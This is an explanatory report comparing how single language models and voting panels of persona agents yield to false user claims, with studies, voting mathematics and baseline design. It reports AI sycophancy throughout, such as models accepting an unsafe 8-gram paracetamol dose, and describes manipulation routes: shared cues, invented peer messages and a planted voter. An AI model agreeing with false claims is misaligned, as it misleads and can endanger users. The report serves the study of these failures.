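# Sycophancy and manipulation in voting panels of language model agents, compared with single models

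## What is a voting panel of language model agents, and what would count as swaying it?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a text continues from a very large body of examples. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is one or more calls to such a model, with its own instructions, ending in an answer or a vote. The instructions may give the agent a persona, meaning a role or character such as "sceptical economist". A panel is a group of agents whose answers are combined into one by a vote.

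*Minority Sentinel* (2026), which studies debates between agents, uses prompts to give agents personas. The "Rigorous Auditor" must verify each step and distrust groupthink, the "Balanced Analyst" is open to better arguments, and the "Intuitive Challenger" is told that it "can sometimes be swayed by confident-sounding arguments from others". Each persona also runs on a different company's model, so a difference between two voters may come from the role, the model or both. Many panels are simpler, using either one model with several personas or several models without personas.

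People build panels hoping to catch the mistakes of individual models, including their tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### One question, four systems

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day, and insists that the answer is 8 grams because a friend who works in a pharmacy said so. The usual limit is 4 grams.

The simplest system calls the model once, and the model reads the message, including the 8 grams, and writes one answer. Models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same message may get a different answer if it is sent again, but a user who gets a bad answer has no other answer to compare it with.

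Repeated sampling makes use of that randomness. The same model receives the same prompt N times, and the system returns the most frequent answer, which is the y that maximises the count Σ 1[yᵢ = y]. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method, with up to 40 samples per question. On a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of that time, from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The correct answer can still win if only 30% of samples are right, provided the wrong answers are spread over many values. The paracetamol question may not meet this condition, because the user has named a wrong value and the wrong answers can concentrate on it.

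A panel of personas with independent ballots might consist of a hospital pharmacist, a toxicologist and a family doctor, all of them the same model under different instructions. The ballots are independent only in that no agent sees another's answer before it votes. All three agents still read the user's message and can make the same error. If the family doctor accepts 8 grams and the other two answer 4, the panel answers 4.

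In a panel that discusses before voting, each persona writes an opinion, reads the others', and may change its mind. Discussion can correct an error, as when the toxicologist explains that 8 grams a day can damage the liver. It can also spread an error, as when the family doctor writes first and argues persuasively for the 8-gram dose.

Whether any of these panels is harder to sway than a single model depends on how the single model is used as a baseline. One call with a bare prompt is an easy baseline to beat. A fairer baseline is to sample the model repeatedly, with as many calls as the panel makes, or to call it once with a prompt instructing it to be accurate.

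### Sycophancy and manipulation

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a view because someone in the conversation holds it, and sacrifices accuracy or its own judgement to do so. Agreement alone is not evidence of sycophancy. If the user had said 4 grams, the model should have agreed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. It is not always easy to tell whether agreement is inappropriate, since what a user says is also some evidence of what is true.

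The paracetamol case is factual sycophancy, because the model accepts a claim that anyone could check and find false. It would be opinion sycophancy if the user said paracetamol should be a prescription drug and a previously neutral model adopted that view as its own. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, defined the two forms in roughly this way and tested whether they are the same inside a model. They trained simple classifiers to detect sycophancy from a model's internal activity. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier trained on factual cases scored 0.91 on factual cases and 0.61 on opinion cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, the score fell only from 0.98 to 0.91. For at least some models, then, a panel that rejects false claims about doses could still adopt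 a user's opinions.

The two forms also need different measurements. For facts, researchers can measure the yield rate, the share of initially correct answers that change to the wrong answer someone asserts. Opinions have no correct answer, so researchers have to compare the model's stance under pressure with its stance without pressure.

Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to change a system's output by giving it misleading input. Sycophancy is a disposition of the model, whereas manipulation is an act by someone else. A user who knows the dose limit and invents the friend in the pharmacy to get 8 grams into a leaflet is manipulating the model, but a user who misremembers the dose is not, even though the model may receive the same words from both. A sycophantic model is easier to manipulate.

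The habit of agreeing probably comes partly from training on human approval. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. If people like being told they are right, this training rewards agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found signs that this had shaped the assistants of that time. Across 15,000 pairs of answers, whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it, although people also favoured truthful answers.

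Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) have since derived the mechanism mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, let r be the reward, and let β measure how strongly training optimises for reward. When β is small, the rate of agreement changes by about β·Cov(A, r), with the covariance taken over the model's answers before this training. Agreement therefore increases when answers that endorse the false belief receive a higher average reward than those that do not.

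How often people prefer agreeable answers is less clear than it seemed in 2023. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three preference datasets and found that people chose the more agreeable answer over the less agreeable one by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right. Sycophancy also starts before approval training. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested models from four families before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the models gave way to pressure at least as often before this training as after it.

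### Three routes to a wrong vote

A shared cue is a claim or message that every voter sees before voting. The user's figure of 8 grams is one, because it appears in the prompts of the pharmacist, the toxicologist and the family doctor. A mistaken and persistent user can sway a panel this way without any attacker. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested a shared cue on a panel of six models, without personas, labeling content as safe or unsafe. When all six read a message in which invented peers gave the wrong label, the majority vote labeled every harmless item unsafe. When the invented peers abstained, it labeled 43% of the harmless items unsafe.

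Messages between voters can sway a panel only if the agents discuss. Suppose the family doctor gives in to the user and writes a paragraph defending 8 grams. The other two agents then receive this sycophantic answer as a colleague's opinion. Kumarappan and Mujoo measured how such messages affect a single voter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 400 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly and confidently without pressure. A user's flat assertion of a wrong answer flipped 44% of its answers. Arguments from three other models, all for the same wrong answer, flipped 76%. The researchers prepared the arguments in advance, assigned no personas and took no vote, so these figures describe one voter under pressure, not a panel.

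A planted voter is an agent that someone has made to argue or vote for a wrong answer. For example, someone who wants the 8-gram figure published could tamper with the toxicologist's instructions. If the three agents vote independently, the planted toxicologist succeeds only if one of the two honest voters also errs. If they discuss the question before voting, it can try to cause that error.

A single call has no other voters, and repeated sampling has none in the relevant sense, so the shared cue is the only one of the three routes that applies to them. Adding personas creates seats that an attacker can fill, and adding discussion lets the voters communicate. A panel is safer overall only if any protection it brings outweighs these added vulnerabilities.

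### How often single models give way

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* (Hazare, Goel and colleagues, May 2026) tested five leading models on 200 invented clinical cases. Each case started from a unanimous and correct treatment recommendation, which simulated users with nine different personas then challenged. Overall, 7.1% of responses were sycophantic, from 2.4% for the least sycophantic model to 15.3% for the most. The rate varied more by persona, from 1.7% to 19.3%. The models gave way more often to vulnerable personas than to authority figures, and most often to a medical student. Only the simulated users had personas, so the study did not test whether a persona makes an agent harder to sway.

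Other tests give much higher figures. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) asked five models questions about images and had a user assert a wrong answer. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated patient press a mistaken diagnosis on nine models over three turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of five user messages and five replies.

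| Test | What counts as giving way | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hazare and colleagues | Sycophantic response to a challenge against a correct treatment | 7.1% overall; 2.4 to 15.3% by model |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | The patient's wrong diagnosis becomes the model's leading one | 23.2% overall |
| Islam and colleagues | The final answer becomes the user's wrong one, after a single message | 17.0 to 59.6% by model |
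| Pulipaka and colleagues | Unwarranted agreement, praise or advice anywhere in the conversation | 26.2 to 64.4% by model |

Differences between models cannot explain the whole gap, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested on both the clinical cases and the image questions. It gave way in at most 15.3% of responses on the clinical cases, but in an average of 40.1% on the image questions. Much depends on the form of the pressure. On the image questions, a bare statement of the wrong answer changed Sonnet 4.6's answer in 60.4% of cases, while a user's expression of conviction did so in 14.4%. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) shows the same dependence in six older models that judged whether a fixed set of hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of the verdicts, while contradicting the model outright changed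 15.5 to 34%.

The length of the exchange also matters, but not always in the same direction. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the failures their judge cited came after the first reply, so a single-message test would have missed them. On opinions, *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that the share of verdicts matching the user's side rose from 22% to 71% during direct conversations with 13 models, although some of those matches may have been the model's own view. On the image questions, however, Grok-4.2-Reasoning gave way 10.8% of the time when the pressure came after it had answered, compared with 36.9% when the question and pressure came together.

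The measured rate also depends on what counts as being swayed. In the diagnosis study, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a patient's plausible but wrong diagnosis in 15.7% of conversations, but it dropped its own leading diagnosis in 41.5%, often for a third one that nobody had proposed. The choice of cases affects the rate too. The clinical study began from recommendations that were unanimously right, which probably kept its rate down, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues drafted each scenario twice and preferred the version on which a trial model failed. Standing instructions also matter a good deal. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, a prompt to put accuracy first cut GPT-6-Astra's failures from 27.4% to 3.1%.

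No single rate, then, can serve as the baseline for every panel. A panel and its baseline must face the same cases under the same pressure, and they should use the same model where possible. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients demanded unnecessary scans, antibiotics and opioids from 19 models, which complied in anywhere from 0% to 100% of encounters, depending on the model. With a spread that wide, the choice of model could easily matter more than the number of voters.

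### Why a panel might do better, and why it might not

The argument for panels is that different voters make different mistakes, so a majority vote can remove errors that are not too common and do not coincide. If the pharmacist and the toxicologist recall the limit while the family doctor leans towards reassurance, they outvote the doctor. Hu and Qu's six models, which had no personas, showed this effect when they saw no peer messages. Individually, they raised a false alarm on 36.4% of harmless items on average, and a majority vote of the same judgements reduced that to 21.6%. However, this compares the panel with its average member, and the best of the six models may have done as well alone as the panel did.

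The voters in a persona panel, however, usually share a model, much of a prompt and a tendency to agree with the user. A persona changes a voter's instructions, but it cannot supply pharmacology that the model never learned, and every voter still sees the user's message. Using a different company's model for each persona should help with gaps in knowledge, but it may do less to reduce the tendency to agree, which Kumarappan and Mujoo found in all four of the model families they tested. If all three personas accept the 8 grams, the user receives a unanimous wrong answer and could reasonably trust it more than the answer from a single call.

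## When does a majority vote cancel a bias, and when does it enlarge it?

The classic argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785 and is named after the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance p of being right, p is above one half, and the voters err independently, then adding voters makes the majority more reliable. Its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) reviews the theorem and its modern variants.

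The same calculation gives the yield rate of a panel. Suppose a user asserts a false claim, each of n agents accepts it with probability q, and n is odd, so that there are no ties. The panel accepts the claim if more than half of the agents do, which happens with probability

P(n, q) = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With five voters, the panel yields if three, four or five of them do. For q = 0.2, those three terms are 0.0512, 0.0064 and 0.0003, so the panel yields 5.8% of the time. For q = 0.6, it yields 68.3% of the time.

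| Yield rate of each voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | over 99.9% |

Adding voters to a panel enlarges a bias when q, each voter's chance of yielding, is above one half, and reduces it when q is below one half. Suppose two voters join an existing panel. They can change the outcome only if one side led by a single vote. They do harm if the honest side led and both yield, and good if the yielding side led and both hold firm. The chances of these two events are in the ratio (1 − q)q² to q(1 − q)², which simplifies to q to 1 − q, so harm is more likely than good exactly when q is above one half.

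When each agent's yield rate is close to 50%, a majority vote amplifies its distance from 50%. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives the amplification factor, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of voters. The factor is 1.9 for five voters and 4.0 for 25, so a yield rate of 52% becomes about 54% with five voters and 58% with 25.

Single models yield at rates on both sides of this line. On the image questions of Islam and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 14.4% or 60.4%, depending on how the user worded the wrong answer. If five voters yielded independently at those rates on every question, and each question had two possible answers, a majority vote would reduce the rate to 2.4% under the first wording and raise it to 68.9% under the second.

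### More than two answers

As with repeated sampling, the most frequent answer to an open question can win with fewer than half the votes. This plurality voting moves the point at which a vote switches from cancelling a bias to enlarging it, which now depends on whether the asserted wrong answer is more common than the right one.

Suppose that, under pressure, each voter gives the right answer 35% of the time, the user's wrong answer 45% of the time, and some other wrong answer, scattered over many values, 20% of the time. A single call yields to the user 45% of the time, but a large panel yields almost always, even though each voter yields less than half the time. If each voter instead gives the right answer 45% of the time and the user's answer 35% of the time, a large panel almost never yields.

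A user who names a particular wrong answer is therefore more dangerous to a plurality vote than one who only makes the voters doubt their own answers. In the diagnosis study by Manoranjan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna often dropped its own diagnosis for a third one that the patient had not suggested. Votes that scatter this way distort the result less than votes that all go to the patient's diagnosis.

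### Why the average yield rate is not enough

The analysis so far assumes that every item (a question and its false claim) is equally likely to flip a voter. But some false claims are hard to believe, and others fit a common misconception.

Two sets of items can have the same average yield rate, 30%, but different majority results. In the first set, each voter independently has a 30% chance of flipping on every item, and a five-vote majority flips on 16.3% of items. In the second, all voters flip on the same 30% of items and none flip on the rest. The majority then flips on 30% of items, as often as a single voter, and adding more voters doesn't change that rate.

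The crossing point at one half applies to each item separately, so voting can raise the overall flip rate when the average is below one half and lower it when the average is above. If half the items flip each voter with probability 60% and the other half flip nobody, the average is 30%, but a five-vote majority flips on 34.1% of all items. If half the items flip everyone and the other half flip each voter with probability 20%, the average is 60%, but a five-vote majority flips on only 52.9%.

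In a very large panel, the majority's error rate depends only on the share of items on which individual voters are more likely to be wrong than right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this in general form, showing that as the panel grows, the error rate approaches the probability that shared conditions push individual voters' accuracy below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related theorem by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in which the reliability of a large group is limited by how often the shared evidence is misleading.

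Independent ballots do not remove this limit. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witness, and if the witness lies convincingly, they tend to reach the same wrong verdict. The user has the role of the witness in the paracetamol example.

### What repeated sampling removes and what it keeps

When one model is sampled repeatedly, each call draws its own random numbers, so the samples are independent once the question and prompt are fixed. They all have the same probability of yielding on that question. If that probability is 10%, yielding is a random lapse, and a majority vote over five samples reduces it to 0.9%. If it is 90%, yielding is systematic, and the same vote raises it to 99.1%.

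In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting hurts on hard questions. He tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics. For each question he drew at least 64 samples and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

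Average accuracy nevertheless rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were rarer than the losses but larger. If a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time and favours a wrong one, voting lowers its accuracy on that question by at most 10 points. If the right answer leads with 45%, voting can raise accuracy by 55 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70.

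Agreement among the samples was not a reliable sign that the vote was right. On questions where at least three quarters of a model's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna also tried accepting the most common answer if at least six of eight samples agreed and drawing 64 samples otherwise. With Qwen, this rule reached 36.8% accuracy, compared with 36.9% for always drawing 64.

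These are old, small models that do not reason at length, and Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Nobody pressed a wrong answer on them, either. But a model that leans towards a wrong answer will lean the same way in the next sample, and that mechanism does carry over.

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested the mechanism more directly, with 13 open-weight models, up to 30 agents per team and no personas. They estimated how often each model gave each answer to each question, and used those frequencies to predict the accuracy of a plurality vote. Across 650 combinations of model, task and team size, the predictions were off by 0.48 percentage points on average.

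Most models in that experiment had to answer before explaining, and going from one agent to 30 changed their accuracy by only −1.0 to +1.0 points. The two models that reasoned before answering gained 7.2 and 2.8 points, probably because the written reasoning takes a different path in each sample, so more of the errors are random. Raising the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, made Qwen2.5-7B's answers more varied but did not change the accuracy of the vote, because the extra variety was among wrong answers.

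Repeated runs correct even less when a model is more consistent. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models stand in for individual voters and ran each model five times per voter. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not detectably change the error rate for the worst-represented group.

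### How many votes a correlated panel is worth

A simple formula measures how much the voters duplicate each other. Let Xᵢ be 1 if voter i yields and 0 if not. Each Xᵢ has variance q(1 − q). If every pair of voters has error correlation r, the covariance of each pair is r·q(1 − q). The share of voters who yield is the average of the Xᵢ, and its variance is

[n·q(1 − q) + n(n − 1)·r·q(1 − q)] / n² = q(1 − q)·[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

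For m independent voters the variance would be q(1 − q)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five voters with a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7 independent voters. As the number of voters n grows, the equivalent number of independent voters m approaches but never exceeds 1/r, so at r = 0.1 even a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten. Measured values of r for language models are often much higher than 0.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges were equivalent to about two independent ones.

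For repeated samples of one model, Fortuna and Bertalanič express r as the variance of the success probability across items, divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average success probability. The same formula holds with yield rates in place of success rates. Then r is 0 if all items are equally likely to flip a voter, and 1 if each item flips either every voter or none.

The effective number measures how much the vote share varies around its average, but it does not determine how often the majority is wrong. The following calculations show this for an average yield rate of 30%.

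| How the items flip voters | r | Effective votes out of 5 | Panel yield rate, 5 voters | Panel yield rate, 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item: 30% chance per voter | 0 | 5 | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| 15.5% of items: everyone; the rest: 17.1% chance per voter | 0.43 | 1.8 | 18.8% | 15.5% |
| Half the items: 60% chance per voter; the rest: no one | 0.43 | 1.8 | 34.1% | 42.3% |
| 30% of items: everyone; the rest: no one | 1 | 1 | 30% | 30% |

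The two middle rows have the same average and the same correlation, but the vote helps in one and hurts in the other. A common shortcut, given in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), estimates the majority's accuracy by putting the effective number into a bell-curve approximation. For five voters, it gives a yield rate of about 28% in both rows, which is wrong in both. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) likewise notes that, with three voters, the correlations between pairs do not determine the chance that all three are right.

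When the correlation between voters' errors is close to 1, a majority vote is about as accurate as a single voter. In the same study, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made calls on share prices with an error correlation of 0.96, so their three votes were worth 1.03 independent votes. A majority of independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time, which implies that a single voter was right about 60% of the time. The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time.

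Correlation can also be negative, and then voting works better than Condorcet's formula predicts. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits the political scientist Krishna Ladha with working out this case in 1992. If three personas each yield on a different third of the items, each has a yield rate of 33%, but the other two outvote it every time, so the panel never yields. This is the ideal for persona panels, and it requires roles that make the voters fail on different items.

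### The error that more voters cannot remove

The table above uses invented sets of items. To estimate the limit for a real panel, one needs a model of how shared influences vary from item to item. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a standard one from the study of credit risk, where many borrowers default together in a bad economy. Each voter i has a hidden score on each item,

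Zᵢ = √ρ·W + √(1 − ρ)·εᵢ,

and is right if the score falls below a cut-off. W is the part that all voters share on that item, which for a yielding panel could be how convincing the user's message is. εᵢ is the voter's own part. W and the εᵢ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two voters. The cut-off is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. With this cut-off, each voter is right with probability p.

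As the panel grows, the voters' own parts cancel. About half of them have a negative εᵢ and half a positive one, so the middle voter's score approaches √ρ·W. The majority is then wrong whenever √ρ·W exceeds the cut-off, which gives

error with infinitely many voters = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, a single voter errs 20% of the time, and an infinite panel still errs about 13.9% of the time, since Φ(−Φ⁻¹(0.8)/√0.6) = Φ(−0.842/0.775) = Φ(−1.087) ≈ 0.139. If the errors were independent, the panel's error would fall to zero.

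The correlation ρ is between the voters' hidden scores, while the r in the effective-number formula is between their errors, which are only ever 0 or 1. For voters who are right 80% of the time, ρ = 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.37. The formula then gives a ceiling of 2.7 votes, but putting in 0.6 by mistake would give 1.7.

Li and Hai estimated ρ from 174,384 votes by 28 language models, without personas, on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Between open-weight models of different families, ρ averaged about 0.6, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0.24 to 0.85. Over that range, if each voter is right 80% of the time, an infinitely large panel would make between 21% and 90% as many errors as a single voter. For repeated short answers from the same model, the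 median estimate was 1.00, and a majority vote over three samples brought almost no gain.

In practice, increasing the panel from three voters to 25 reduced the average loss, a cost-weighted measure of errors, on three of the four tasks. It slightly increased the loss on mathematics, where many of the smaller models did little better than chance.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) shows that when voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, even the best rule for combining their votes cannot get below the limit for a majority vote. The proof covers only rules that use the votes alone. A system that also reads the voters' reasoning has more information, and the one in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recovered many correct minority answers.

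The common-factor model is an assumption. Under it, an infinite panel always errs less often than a single voter when p is above one half, but in the third row of the table a large panel errs more often. The model fits best where the persuasiveness of false claims varies smoothly, and less well where one kind of claim pushes each voter's chance of error just past one half.

### Requiring more or fewer votes than a majority

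A panel can also use a different threshold, accepting a claim only if at least k of its n voters approve it. Someone checking a medical leaflet might require all five agents to agree. If each agent independently approves a wrong dose 20% of the time, all five approve it only 0.03% of the time. But requiring unanimity also rejects many correct doses. If each agent independently approves a correct dose 80% of the time, all five approve it only 33% of the time. And if every agent approves the same 20% of wrong doses, requiring unanimity catches none of them.

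The best threshold therefore depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, how common false claims are, and how often the voters err together. Li and Hai scored each rule by a loss, defined as the share of good items rejected plus κ times the share of bad items accepted. A large κ means accepting bad items is very harmful or bad items are common. They multiplied the loss by 100, so a panel that rejects everything scores 100, and averaged it over five values of κ from 0.25 to 4. For each panel of three to nine voters, they chose the threshold using half of the items and measured the loss on the other half.

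| How the panel's threshold was set | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Chosen for the costs, treating errors as independent | 52.50 |
| Chosen for the costs, with correlation modelled | 50.77 |

Most of the improvement came from matching the threshold to the costs. Modelling the correlation added 1.73 points, although it changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases. Compared with a majority vote, the better thresholds reduced the loss by 20% for panels that included different models, but by only 2% for panels made of repeated samples from one model. When voters nearly always agree, every threshold produces nearly the same decision.

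Correlated errors also make a unanimous vote less reliable. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the probability that a unanimous panel of n independent voters is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)ⁿ), where p is the probability that each voter is right and q = 1 − p. For five voters who are right 80% of the time, that is 99.9%. If their errors coincide completely, every vote is unanimous and the panel is right only 80% of the time, though the user sees five matching answers in both cases.

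Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an item is good than approval with one dissent. Li and Hai give an example with nine voters who each approve 75% of good items and 25% of bad ones, but whose errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones. All nine tend to approve a misleading bad item, while at least one often rejects a good item, so eight approvals are stronger evidence than nine.

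## How can real robustness be told from a side effect of counting votes?

Suppose a single call to a model yields to 30% of false claims and a panel of five personas yields to 18%. The panel's lower rate could come from the personas, from the vote over five answers, or from both. Separating the two effects takes four measurements with the same model, claims and wording.

| System | Hypothetical yield rate |
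|---|---|
| One call, no persona | 30% |
| Five calls, no persona, majority vote | 27% |
| Average of the five personas, one call each | 20% |
| The five personas, majority vote | 18% |

The persona prompts account for the fall from 30% to 20%. That part of the gain needs no panel, because calling the model once with one of the five personas picked at random also gives 20%. Voting over the personas adds the last 2 of the 12 points, slightly less than the 3 points that voting adds without personas.

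Few experiments report all four numbers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) comes closest, with 23 open-weight models and four sets of 100 questions, although the models faced no pressure to accept a false claim and the personas debated before voting. A single call was right 80.4% of the time on average, and three personas debating for three rounds were right 81.9% of the time. A majority vote over nine independent samples of the same model, which used as many calls as the persona debate, reached 84.8%, and a debate without personas reached 84.4%. The extra calls improved accuracy, but adding personas removed more than half of the gain. Comparing the personas only with a single call would hide this loss. Most of the models were small, and some personas were deliberately strange, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, so the loss may be smaller with other models and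 personas.

Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, had 31 personas vote independently on which of two stories was more like a third. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, the average persona was right 71.9% of the time and the vote was right 74.5% of the time. They report no run without a persona, so the 2.6-point gain measures the effect of voting, but we can't tell whether the personas made each voter better or worse.

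### The baseline decides the verdict

The same votes can make a panel look good or bad, depending on which single model it is compared with. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, without personas. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, almost ten percentage points above the models' average accuracy of 0.746. But the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and three other models also beat the vote.

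At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude from this that the group "knows" the answers and the vote fails to recover them. The figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because each question had four options, and 15 people guessing independently would include at least one right answer on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions. A more informative finding is that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, since wrong answers this concentrated can win a plurality vote.

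The average member is a reasonable baseline for someone who cannot tell which member is best. But it is easy to beat, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that an influential earlier study in favour of panels used it. Someone who can test the members beforehand should compare the panel with the best of them.

But the best member must be chosen on a separate set of items. If five personas each have a true yield rate of 20% and err independently, the luckiest will show a rate of about 15% on a test of 100 items. Comparing the panel with that persona on the same items would be unfair to the panel. Selection can also make a panel look better than it is. Upravitelev and colleagues searched for the best eight of their personas on 200 practice items, where those eight scored 82.0%. On 400 new items they scored 70.5%, and the simple vote scored 70.25%. Luck probably explains little of the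 Colombian result, because Gemini's lead over each of the other models was statistically significant.

A third baseline gives the single model as many calls as the panel gets. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), three agents debated for three rounds, so the single model got nine samples. For all three models tested, average accuracy rose when the number of samples went from three to six, and again from six to nine. Giving the baseline only three samples would therefore make the panel look better than it is.

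Debating panels sometimes outperform a vote over the same number of calls. In *MADIAVE* (2025), a test of inferring unstated attributes of products, GPT-4o scored 85.68% with one call, 86.69% with a vote over ten calls and 87.91% with a ten-call debate. Debate beat the vote by 1.22 points, but comparing it with a single call would have put the gain at 2.23. Debate also uses more tokens (the word fragments that models process) for the same number of calls, because agents reread each other's answers. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, this made debate use 3.4 times as many tokens as nine separate samples. Independent votes avoid most of this extra processing.

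In *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026), five small models each drafted answers to 270 questions. In the "best single" baseline, GPT-4o read all five drafts of an answer and picked one. This baseline won 82.5% of the time, while the best of three deliberation procedures, a staged debate, won 13.8%. Despite its name, the baseline is a panel with a strong selector, so the result does not show that one model call beats five.

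The scoring also favoured the baseline. GPT-4o judged the final answers, and it had also selected the baseline's answer. Two of the deliberation procedures relied on the weaker GPT-4o-mini to make their choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a second judge, agreed with 78.1% of the baseline's wins, so GPT-4o's bias toward its own choices probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The experiment suggests that a capable selector can help more than a debate, but it involved no majority vote and no attempt to mislead anyone.

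### Did the claim cause the change?

An agent that changes its answer after a false claim might have changed it anyway. To test for this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once with only that line deleted. They counted only the difference between the two as the effect of the objection. On the deeper arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers with no objection, and a plain flip rate would have included those changes as sycophancy.

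Asking again matters most when the first answer was not the agent's usual one. If an agent says 4 grams in 30% of its samples and 8 grams in the rest, a researcher who keeps a run in which it said 4 and then asks afresh will probably get 8, whatever the user says. Huang and Zhang put such uncharacteristic answers into the conversation. For nine of ten models, adding a line with a user's opposing opinion then raised the rate of return to the usual answer by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points compared with adding no line, and the content of the line made little difference.

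Counting votes can make a panel look more robust than a single model. A majority vote over several samples starts from a lucky correct answer less often than a single call does. If researchers measure yielding only on items that each system first got right, the single call will have more lucky answers that can change under pressure.

When the pressure comes from other agents, the control also has to include other agents. Hu and Qu showed their voters six peers who abstained, which alone raised the average false-alarm rate by 20 points, to 56.5%. Subtracting that rate rules out a second request or the presence of peers as the explanation. It does not show whether the remaining effect comes from the wrong label or from the names and phrasing that came with it.

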